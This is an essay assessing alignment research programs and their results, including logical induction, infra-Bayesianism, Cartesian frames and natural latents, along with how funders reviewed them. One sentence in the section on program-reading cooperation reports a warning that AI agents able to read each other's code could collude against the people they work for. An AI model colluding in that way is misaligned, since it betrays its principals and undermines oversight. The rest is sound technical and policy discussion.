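Freedom to change direction is the condition that held best. Wentworth received money for open-ended research, and MIRI's largest result from its 2015 competition grant was on a subject its plan did not mention. If HHMI's scientists did better because they could abandon bad ideas quickly, alignment researchers should have benefited too.

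The alignment researchers had much less security. Azoulay and colleagues based their study on their coauthor Gustavo Manso's theory that people explore more if they know in advance that early failure will not end their funding. Several alignment researchers received one short grant after another, which can add up to many years of support but does not give them that assurance at the start.

The difference in feedback matters more. Capecchi's reviewers were wrong about gene targeting, but four years later he could show them the altered genes. The closest parallel in alignment is logical induction. Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI because the work impressed one leading machine learning researcher. That researcher could judge whether the theorem was new and important mathematics, but nobody could test by experiment whether it would make a highly capable AI system safer.

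Without that feedback, an increase in both successes and failures is worth less. HHMI's failures did little harm beyond the money spent, because other biologists could ignore the papers that led nowhere and build on the ones that worked. Suppose a funder supports ten alignment researchers and one of them has an idea that would work. If no one can tell which one, the funder cannot expand the right program and AI developers do not know which idea to use. The field still gains something if the idea is available when a test becomes possible, but that benefit is slower and less certain than the one HHMI received.

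HHMI also became stricter over time. About 16% of its scientists lost their appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second. The quantity and impact of their papers made no clear difference to the first decision but a large difference to the second. Eminent scientists whom HHMI did not fund reviewed the renewals. The Long-Term Future Fund published no comparable outside review when it renewed Vanessa Kosoy's funding, and neither did Open Philanthropy for its 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI. Alignment funders thus followed HHMI more closely in trusting researchers than in reviewing their work later.

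The evidence on novelty probably transfers better because it concerns how reviewers react to unfamiliar ideas, not how anyone measures success. A standard panel would probably have given the four programs lower scores than equally good conventional proposals. The size of this penalty is uncertain, and the penalty cannot explain all of MIRI's poor reviews in 2016, in which reviewers identified specific faults in finished papers. Group discussion cannot explain the poor reviews either, because the reviewers wrote their assessments before Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors met to compare impressions.

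In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, medical reviewers were harsher about proposals in subjects they knew well. If alignment researchers behave in the same way, the enthusiastic references from MIRI's circle should count for more than praise from outsiders. But the medical reviewers did not know whose proposals they were reading, whereas the referees for Wentworth and Kosoy knew whose work they were recommending. Personal loyalties and shared commitments might therefore have made their references too favourable. A funder could test for this bias by asking researchers to assess unsigned work from several programs, although in a field this small many of them would recognise the author.

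## What agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda proved

Theorems are some of the best evidence of what these two programs produced, because readers can check them without trusting the authors. The best-known result of agent foundations is logical induction, and the central idea of the learning-theoretic agenda is infra-Bayesianism. Logical induction drops standard theory's assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses about the world is exactly true. No real machine can satisfy either assumption.

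### Why mathematics breaks probability theory

Standard probability theory does not allow a sensible guess about an unknown digit of pi. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace the problem to the rule that a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. In logic, a true mathematical statement follows from any other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so you would have to be as sure of the digit's true value as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

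I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. Later proposals suspended the rule until someone proved the connection between two statements, but did not settle which probabilities to use until then.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner sets new prices every day and must buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works through possible proofs. By day 100, for example, it might have found every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most 100 characters.

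Traders are computer programs that try to profit from bad prices. Each day a trader receives all the prices so far, including that day's, and places its orders. It must be "efficiently computable", meaning that its computing time grows at most polynomially: on day n it may take n² or n¹⁰ steps, but not 2ⁿ.

The prover will never prove or disprove some statements, so a trader cannot always wait for its shares to pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value the trader's cash and shares under every way of labelling statements true or false that fits what the prover has found so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but can rise without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them.

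A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, while shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares in each cost $5 in total. At least ten of the twenty shares must be worth $1 each, so the trader gains at least $5, and it can repeat the trade every day until the prices change.

The logical induction criterion relaxes the requirement in an old argument for probability theory, which says that anyone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets certain to lose money. Avoiding every such set of bets would take complete knowledge of logic. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to opponents with limited computing time.

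### Betting on far digits of pi

Some digits of pi are so far out that nobody can compute them in time to set a price. Garrabrant and colleagues choose a series of these digits using the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the fourth position is already too large to write out. About one in ten of the chosen digits should be a 7. Suppose the market prices the statement "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for every new digit.

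A trader buys a share in one digit for 5 cents, waits until the prover has settled that digit, and then buys a share in the newest one. After 1,000 settled digits it has spent $50 and collected about $100, for a profit of about $50. After a million digits the profit is about $50,000, and it keeps growing as long as the price stays at 5 cents.

The trader waits to limit its possible losses. If it bought a share every day, unsettled shares would pile up, and it could lose more and more if they all proved worthless. By waiting, it never has more than 5 cents at stake on unsettled digits. An unlucky run of settled digits can still cost it a limited amount of money, but the proportion of 7s eventually approaches 10% and the profits outgrow the early losses. The trader therefore exploits the market, so these prices cannot come from a logical inductor.

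If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell shares instead. It would collect 15 cents per share and pay out $1 on one share in ten, again gaining 5 cents per share on average. The price in a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents for later and later digits.

The argument assumes, without proof, that no efficient rule can pick out digits of pi that are 7 more or less often than one time in ten. If there is such a rule, a trader could use it, and the prices would come to reflect it. The argument also doesn't show when the price will improve. The prover may need longer than the age of the universe to settle one digit, and the trader makes no new purchase until it does.

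### How the algorithm finds its prices

The criterion is useful only if some set of prices can meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can, by giving an algorithm that produces it.

The algorithm works from a list of all efficiently computable traders, adding one more each day. It runs each trader with a budget of $1, again with $2, and so on, and shrinks any order that could lose more than the budget. It then combines all these versions into one large trader, giving much less weight to those further down the list. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so the algorithm only has to stop the combined trader from exploiting it.

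To do this, it looks for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. Because the trader's orders and the prices depend on each other, every trader must respond to prices continuously, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in its orders. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some set of prices stays the same when the price of every share the combined trader wants to buy is raised and the price of every share it wants to sell is lowered. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit.

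The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying one set of prices after another. It accepts prices that let the combined trader gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and half the previous day's limit on each later day, so the total gain always stays below $1.

Continuity also lets the market price statements about itself, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". A share of that statement is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and nothing otherwise. Traders that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no stable price. With continuous traders, the price of such statements gets so close to 50 cents that no trader can reliably tell which side it is on.

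### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that a good reasoner about mathematics might have. No computable method can have all of them, because three conflict. They designed the algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten other properties follow. The table lists the main guarantees.

| Guarantee | What it means |
|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every statement settles down; otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high |
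| Consistency in the limit | The final prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and refutable statements at $0 |
| Learning ahead of proof | If a fast program lists theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is |
| Logical relations | If exactly one of three statements is true in each of a series of cases, their prices come to add up to $1 before the prover knows which |
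| Calibration | About 80% of statements priced near 80 cents are true, if that proportion settles down |
| Open-mindedness | A statement that nobody can prove or refute does not end up at $0 or $1 |
| Self-knowledge | Prices for statements about the market's own current prices become accurate |
| Self-trust | Today's price comes to match the price the market expects to set later |

Learning ahead of proof is the most striking of these. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones that he could not yet prove.

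Self-trust is relevant to the obstacle that Fallenstein and Kumar had to get around, because Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself but not how confident a reasoner can become. For any length that can be computed, a logical inductor comes to give a high probability to the claim that no proof shorter than that length derives a contradiction from arithmetic. It remains uncertain whether arithmetic is consistent in general.

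The guarantees also imply "inductive coherence", the subject of one of the papers that did badly in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review. This supports Soares's defence that the weaker papers were steps towards a stronger result.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They also prove that, for any logical inductor, no computable formula gives the time it needs to get close to the right price for a theorem, so a faster computer would not remove the main difficulty. Such a formula would make it possible to decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

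The guarantees also apply only in the long run. If someone sets every price to zero on day 23, the market is still a logical inductor, so a person who has to make a decision that day gets no assurance. One of the 2016 reviewers made the same complaint about inductive coherence, and it also applies to the stronger result.

These limits make the result less useful, but they are not faults in the proofs. The result is new, although parts of it have precedents. John Langford and others had already designed a learning algorithm that bets on events, and in 2012 Abram Demski had found a computable method whose probabilities are consistent in the limit. Logical induction added the ability to recognise patterns long before they are proved.

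### Who has built on logical induction

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the small branch of theory that studies uncertainty about logic, and restates the algorithm as a prediction market.

Logical induction assigns probabilities but does not choose actions or decide what to think about next, and other researchers have worked on these gaps. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of good decisions for agents that cannot work out every logical consequence. These agents face a series of choices, including bets on digits of pi and games against other agents. Demski's two co-authors were computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University.

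*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) builds on work by Paul Christiano. A heuristic estimator would estimate a quantity from an argument about it, even one that falls short of a proof, whereas a logical inductor relies on methods that have done well so far. The difference matters for safety because a good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence about a rare failure.

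MIRI researchers also helped develop reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same devices. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continues that work and cites logical induction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies systems that learn alongside one another. It uses a fixed-point argument to show that a predictor can consult an oracle whose answers depend on the predictor's forecasts.

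In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine proposes using logical induction in a setting closer to current AI, where AI agents can read each other's code before they interact. An agent may need to estimate another program's behavior before it can prove anything about it, and logical induction offers a precise way to update that estimate while the agent searches for a proof.

### Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

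Levine begins with an older theorem from agent foundations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, one solution is to cooperate only with an exact copy. This fails if the other program differs only in spacing.

A group that included Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky designed FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, according to which arithmetic can prove a statement P if it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".

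If arithmetic could prove the statement "both FairBots cooperate", each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. As long as arithmetic proves only true things about these programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

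Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, later extended the argument to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. How long the search must be is still an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have checked proofs of this kind of cooperation in Lean, a computer system for verifying mathematics, and have automated the writing of such proofs for pairs of programs. This work is about as certain to be correct as mathematics can be.

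The usefulness of proof-based cooperation is less certain. Researchers including Oesterheld and Conitzer have studied programs that run each other's code instead of looking for proofs, which supporters consider more robust. Levine warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could also use it to collude against the people they work for. Proving what a trained network will do is much harder than reasoning about FairBot, because the network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than a few readable lines of code.

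### Embedded agency, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

Uncertainty about logic is one of five problems that Rice and Manheim list under agent foundations, citing Demski and Garrabrant's 2019 account, *Embedded Agency*. The others also come from treating an agent as part of its world:

- **Decision theory:** how an agent should compare actions when its own choice is a fact that others can predict.
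- **Embedded world models:** how an agent can model a world that is larger than the agent and contains it.
- **Robust delegation:** how an agent can build a successor that keeps its goals, even if the successor is more capable.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how an agent can keep its own parts from working towards different goals.

*Embedded Agency* describes problems without solving them, so its value depends on whether it leads researchers to useful questions. Garrabrant followed it with two mathematical frameworks.

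Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, describe a division between an agent and its environment. Each frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. Textbook models take one such table as given, while Garrabrant studied how different tables can describe the same world. For example, the agent could be a whole company or only one of its departments.

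Suppose the table's columns are "rain" and "dry", and its rows are "open the umbrella" and "leave it closed". The agent controls the umbrella, because one row guarantees that it is open and the other guarantees that it is closed. Now suppose the table also has rows for "open it only if it rains" and "open it only if it is dry". Under this definition, which doesn't refer to sensors, the agent can observe whether it rains because it can choose any combination of responses to rain and dry weather.

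It follows that an agent cannot both control and observe the same fact. If it could, one of its options would make the fact false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false, which is impossible. The proof is short and correct, but finding the boundary of an agent inside a real system would take much more. The tables were also not entirely new, because mathematicians had already studied them as Chu spaces.

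Finite factored sets, from 2021, concern the order in which things happen. For example, suppose bit A is 1 with a probability of 80%, and bit B matches A with a probability of 75%. Their correlation alone does not show which came first. But the chance that they match is 75% whatever A is, while it is about 92% if B is 1 and 43% if B is 0. Whether they match is therefore independent of A but not of B. Unless this is a coincidence, A came earlier.

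Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes start from a fixed list of variables, such as two bits. Garrabrant's framework also considers variables defined from them, such as whether the bits match. It describes every possible outcome as a combination of basic factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two variables' histories share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that treats the factors as independent.

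This adds to the theory of causality, and Garrabrant and five co-authors generalised it in 2024. Exact independence is hard to establish from limited data. Neither framework offers a practical way to find an agent's options, or the basic factors, in a trained network.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The strongest guarantees for this method assume that one of the hypotheses is true. If none is, the agent can become very confident in a false one. Even AIXI cannot always meet this condition, because it considers only computable worlds, and a world that contains AIXI is not computable. Real agents have a similar problem, because the world contains people and machines at least as complicated as they are.

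Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this problem. A hypothesis becomes a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For instance, a hypothesis might be only that each day has at least a 30% chance of rain. This can be exactly true even if the agent has no model that predicts a given day's weather. The agent finds each plan's lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, then chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

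Suppose a delivery robot can take a short road over an old bridge or a longer road around it. The robot has two hypotheses, that the bridge is sound and that it is weak. The table gives the robot's expected utility in each case.

| Plan | Bridge is sound | Bridge is weak | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Long road | 60 | 50 | 50 |

A Bayesian robot that is 90% sure the bridge is sound expects 90 from the short road and 59 from the long one, so it crosses the bridge. An infra-Bayesian robot that keeps both hypotheses in its set takes the long road, which guarantees at least 50.

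Neither hypothesis is right if the bridge is sound on 30% of days and weak on the rest. In that case, the short road is worth 30 on average and the long road 53. The guarantee of 50 holds for any mixture of the two hypotheses, even one that changes from day to day in a way the robot cannot predict. It fails if the truth lies outside that set of mixtures, for example if a landslide blocks the long road. If the bridge is always sound, the cautious robot gets 40 less per trip than it would on the short road.

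An infra-Bayesian agent can use ordinary probabilities where it has good grounds for them, and assume the worst case only on questions where it has none.

Learning from evidence is harder, because the distribution that is worst overall may not be the worst after a particular observation. An agent that looked for the worst case again after each observation could abandon a plan that was best at the start. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by tracking what the agent would have gained if events had turned out differently. Suppose a distribution gives a coin a 60% chance of landing tails, and the agent's plan would earn 10 after tails. If the coin lands heads, the rule adds 6 to the plan's value under that distribution before rescaling. The agent's later choices still fit its original plan. With only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

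Robust reinforcement learning already planned for the worst case over sets of possible environments, and the theory of imprecise probability has used sets of distributions for decades. Infra-Bayesianism differs in the extra term in its update rule and in its ability to handle environments that respond to the agent's whole strategy, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does.

Most of the results are theorems about how such agents update and what they can learn. In 2024 Kosoy proved limits on how far an agent can fall short of the best available guarantee while it is still learning which set of distributions belongs to each of its options. Appel and Kosoy extended the result to a much wider class of decisions in 2025.

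### The first infra-Bayesian agents

In 2025 Brittany Gelb published introductions to the motivation and basic mathematics of infra-Bayesianism. A year later, a team of 15 people, mostly with university affiliations, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, with support from a mentoring program for AI safety research. They presented it in a workshop paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026).

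One test offered two options whose chances of paying out could change at every step. The first always had a chance between 30% and 70%, and the second between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second, which always had at least a 40% chance of paying out. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of chances. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed pairs equally likely would have made the same choice, so the test mostly shows that the program works as intended.

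In a version of Newcomb's problem, the open box held $1 and the closed box held $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the closed box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best strategy. However, it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Planning for the worst case also made no difference.

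In the most informative test, agents chose between two options, one with a 70% chance of earning 1 point and the other with a 30% chance. In risky worlds, the 70% option also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the safe and risky worlds as two hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. Each Bayesian agent started with a fixed probability that the world was risky. Regret is how many fewer points an agent is expected to earn than the best strategy would.

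| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong starting belief, but no better than one with the right belief. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was equivalent to choosing the worse option 99 times, compared with once for the Bayesian agent. Each such choice in a safe world loses an average of 0.4 points.

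The comparison also depends on how wrong the Bayesian agent was. Judging by the reported regrets, the agent lost about 10 points on average each time it used the trap. With a loss that large, a Bayesian agent that assigned a risky world a probability above about 4% should also have avoided the trap, at least at first. Infra-Bayesianism is most useful when nobody can estimate even roughly how likely the danger is.

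None of these agents used a neural network. Aryal and colleagues stored a short list of hypotheses and checked each one, which would not work for a large problem. Extending the method to large sets of hypotheses and to function approximation, which neural networks do in modern reinforcement learning, is still an open problem.

### Can this theory describe trained networks?

Critics of this research doubt that it reveals much about the systems that companies build. A logical inductor has an explicit price for every statement it considers, and no efficient trader can exploit it. A language model is not designed to have either property. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well in training, and a theorem about ideal reasoners does not show what those numbers represent. Rice and Manheim describe a more general worry, that a plan is weaker the more assumptions it depends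 on and that each step from a theory to a working system adds another. To rely on logical induction, a developer would have to show that a network approximates a logical inductor, that the approximation keeps the guarantees, and that the guarantees take effect soon enough to matter.

Daniel Dewey had similar doubts in 2017, and nothing in the later work on logical induction or infra-Bayesianism has closed these gaps.

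Supporters reply that the theory can help without describing a network, because it clarifies what a safe system would have to do. Levine divides the development of an AI system into defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. A mistake in the definition carries through to every later stage. If developers never define what it means for a recommendation system to benefit its users, and instead measure how long people use it, training will reward content that makes people angry or addicted. Developers might be able to fix this with a better definition, but not with better training.

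Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that ideal theories have guided practical work before. Nobody can run Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but its basic method of consulting many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in machine learning. Researchers can also relate the variational autoencoder, a common kind of neural network, to Bayesian inference.

These precedents show that the reply is reasonable, but each has a practical method that keeps something recognisable from the ideal, which logical induction does not yet have. Ten years after *Logical Induction*, most of the work that builds on it is still theory.

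The closest thing to an application is a test of language models' forecasts. In 2024 Daniel Paleka, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues scored forecasts by how much a trader could earn from contradictions between them. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The test relies only on the old principle that inconsistent odds lose money, not on the harder theorems about logical inductors. But it shows that a standard for ideal reasoners can be used to measure a real network, even when nobody knows how the network reasons.

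## Natural abstractions: theorems, criticism and tests on neural networks

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis should be easier to connect to trained networks than logical induction or infra-Bayesianism, because it is partly a prediction about what networks will learn.

### The hypothesis and what would follow from it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has compact summaries, that many kinds of mind learn the same ones, and that human concepts are among them. A gas, for example, has compact summaries because every collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their speeds, until only its energy, its volume and the number of molecules help to predict its behavior. Wentworth (2025) points out in *The Plan* that this holds for a superintelligence or an alien too, because it is a fact about the gas.

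*Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, uses the example of a mouse running from a cat to explain why different minds would learn the same summaries. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, but it needs to know the cat's position and direction, as would almost any other animal or machine in its place.

The review splits the hypothesis into nine smaller claims, including the rarely discussed claim that natural abstractions are separate from one another. A mind could track a gear's speed and temperature, or some weighted sum of the two. If every mixture worked equally well, two minds would have no reason to settle on the same one.

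If all three main claims hold, people could use an AI's own concepts to align it. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth hopes to understand abstraction well enough to read those concepts reliably, look for a good goal among them, and redirect the AI's planning towards it. In the best case, human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and even crude alignment methods might work. If human values aren't natural abstractions but the things people value are, such as apples and music, researchers could still understand much of what an AI represents. If the hypothesis is false, they may first have to find ways to make AI systems use human concepts.

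Some readers doubt that the hypothesis, even if true, would make alignment easy. In the discussion of *The Plan* (2022), one objected that an AI might learn what trees are, but that safety would depend on borderline cases, such as whether a palm counts as a tree. Wentworth replied that a word refers to a cluster of similar things, and that the natural abstraction is the cluster's centre and spread, with no sharp boundary. The reader answered that different training data would still move the cluster's edges, where dangerous mistakes are most likely. Another reader argued in 2025 that love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so a different kind of mind might not find them natural. This objection is more serious because alignment needs concepts like these, and examples about gases and gears don't show whether they are natural.

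### Natural latents

In late 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell began to build the theory around natural latents. The definition starts with two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant chunks of a gas. A latent, written Λ, is a variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
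- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. A complete record of X₁ satisfies mediation, because once you have it, X₁ adds no information about X₂, but you usually cannot recover that record from X₂. A constant such as the number 7 satisfies redundancy but accounts for none of the relationship between X₁ and X₂. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a variable that meets both conditions as the smallest summary of everything that one part reveals about the other, and the largest piece of information that you can calculate from each part separately.

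Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose two bits match 75% of the time. They share information, but you cannot infer anything about one with certainty from the other, so no variable can meet both conditions exactly.

### An example with a coin

Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 flips, X₂ is the other 500, and Λ is the coin's chance of landing heads.

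If you think every bias is equally likely, you should consider every number of heads from 0 to 500 equally likely in the second half. After seeing 310 heads in the first half, you can estimate the bias as 62%, give or take about two percentage points, and you should expect about 310 heads in the second half, give or take 15. If you knew the bias was exactly 62%, you would expect 310, give or take 11, and seeing the first half wouldn't change that prediction, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

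It satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the two halves give slightly different estimates. The first 500 flips supply about 3.9 bits of information about the bias, and the other 500 add only about half a bit, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each half therefore contains almost all the information about the bias that the 1,000 flips provide.

A strict version of redundancy needs a less precise latent, because no number of flips can determine the bias exactly. If you round the bias to the nearest ten percentage points, both halves of the flips will usually give the same answer, but they will share a little information that the rounded figure leaves out.

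Wentworth and Lorell worked out a very coarse case, in which the latent is only whether heads or tails is more common. With two batches of 1,000 flips, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

The example depends on grouping the flips. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is not redundant across 1,000 separate flips in the way it is across two halves.

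### Translating one mind's concepts into another's

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever model Bob uses.

This is because X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Bob's latent. Nothing Alice calculates from X₁ can then depend on what she calculates from X₂. But she can calculate her own latent from either part and get the same answer. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

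In the coin example, Bob might think about the coin's shape and centre of mass. If these explain the whole connection between the two halves, they must determine the bias. Bob's concept may contain more information than Alice's, since coins of many shapes can have the same bias.

No other kind of latent gives Alice the guarantee. Bob might use a complete record of X₁ as his latent, which is clumsy but satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent would then have to follow from X₁ alone. He might instead use a complete record of X₂. The guarantee has to cover both cases, so her latent must follow from either record alone, which is the redundancy condition.

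The theorem also allows for small errors:

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once you know Bob's. On the right, ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know Bob's latent, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after you see one part. In the two batches of 1,000 flips, if Bob's latent is the exact bias and Alice's is the more common side, the mediation error is 0 and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. Knowing Bob's latent therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

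The proof is short, but its assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and on what to predict about them, and Bob's concept has to explain everything that connects X₁ and X₂. The theorem also doesn't show that people or neural networks use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that we should expect them to, because a system with limited capacity will tend to pass on the smallest summary that still lets it predict.

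### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their critique in March 2023, before natural latents, so it dealt with Wentworth's earlier results. One was the telephone theorem, named after the game of whispering a message along a line of people. At each step, the information about the original message can stay the same or fall, but not below zero, so it must level off. Whatever survives in the long run passes on without further loss. Wentworth had published a proof sketch about 18 months earlier, and the three reviewers wrote the first full proof.

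Their deepest criticism was that the theory measures information and ignores computation. Some codes are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse, so a coded message can contain all the information in the original and still be unreadable. Similarly, two minds could have abstractions that contain the same information and still be unable to understand each other. Wentworth agreed completely and said it had been his main focus for the past month. The criticism also applies to the later translation theorem, which proves that a translation exists but not that anyone could carry it out.

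The reviewers also objected that the results depend on how you describe a system. Suppose two particles are always both to the left of a line or both to the right. Knowing one position then gives you information about the other, but this redundancy disappears if you describe the system by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and that it makes no sense to mix distant patches of space into one variable. One reviewer answered that the centre of mass of many particles is such a mixture, and that physicists find it perfectly reasonable. The later theorem does not settle the dispute, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the division.

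Another problem was that the telephone theorem describes what happens at infinite distance, while most useful abstractions matter only nearby. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too, and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than expected.

The table gives four more of the criticisms.

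| Criticism | Wentworth's reply |
|---|---|
| No theorem shows that different minds learn the same abstractions, or that abstractions are compact and separate | Mostly agreed, and admitted being "overexcited" in calling compactness nearly proven |
| The claims and proofs are imprecise | It is a mistake to add rigour before finding the right definitions |
| There had been no major experiment almost two years after the project began | Small experiments had guided the theory, and convincing other people could wait |
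| Ordinary research on the inside of networks already studies what their parts represent | Its methods work on small, simple circuits and fail on larger ones |

Wentworth's defence of imprecision is reasonable for a new idea, but it works only if someone checks the details later. In one post Wentworth set some subtleties aside, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", and the reviewers noted that none had. Some of the details were wrong. Wentworth had hoped to prove a result about the form that probabilities take once you know the abstraction, but told the reviewers that the proof had failed and put an 80% chance on the result itself being false.

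One reader, who was working on infra-Bayesianism, thought the review should have criticized the theory for not using learning theory at all. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, the reader argued, the theory should cover what a mind can learn from a given amount of data and computing time.

One of the reviewers later stood by the criticisms but regretted not making the main disagreement clearer. Wentworth's writing about the agenda had been "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewer's own view, and some junior researchers had overestimated its progress.

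### A failed proof and two bounties

The theorems about natural latents allow for small errors, which answered the criticism about infinite distance. The theory had two versions, deterministic and stochastic. You can work out a deterministic natural latent almost exactly from either part. You can learn as much about a stochastic one from either part as from both together, but you may still be unsure of its value.

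For example, a foggy bathroom mirror and goose pimples are both evidence about the temperature. Suppose once you have seen the mirror, goose pimples add almost no information about the temperature. The temperature can then be a stochastic natural latent, even though you still don't know exactly what it is. The deterministic natural latent would be only whether the room is in the range where mirrors fog.

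Stochastic latents are more common in realistic models, but deterministic ones give simpler theorems. The March 2025 draft of Wentworth and Lorell's paper used the stochastic version and needed an awkward extra assumption about how Alice's and Bob's latents were related. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, with errors not much larger.

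They spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. In August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", and claimed their own bounty. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents".

The proof relied on a theorem they had published the same month, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In that theorem, a random guess based on only one of the two parts replaces the latent. The guess should be nearly as good as the original because each part contains nearly the same information about the latent.

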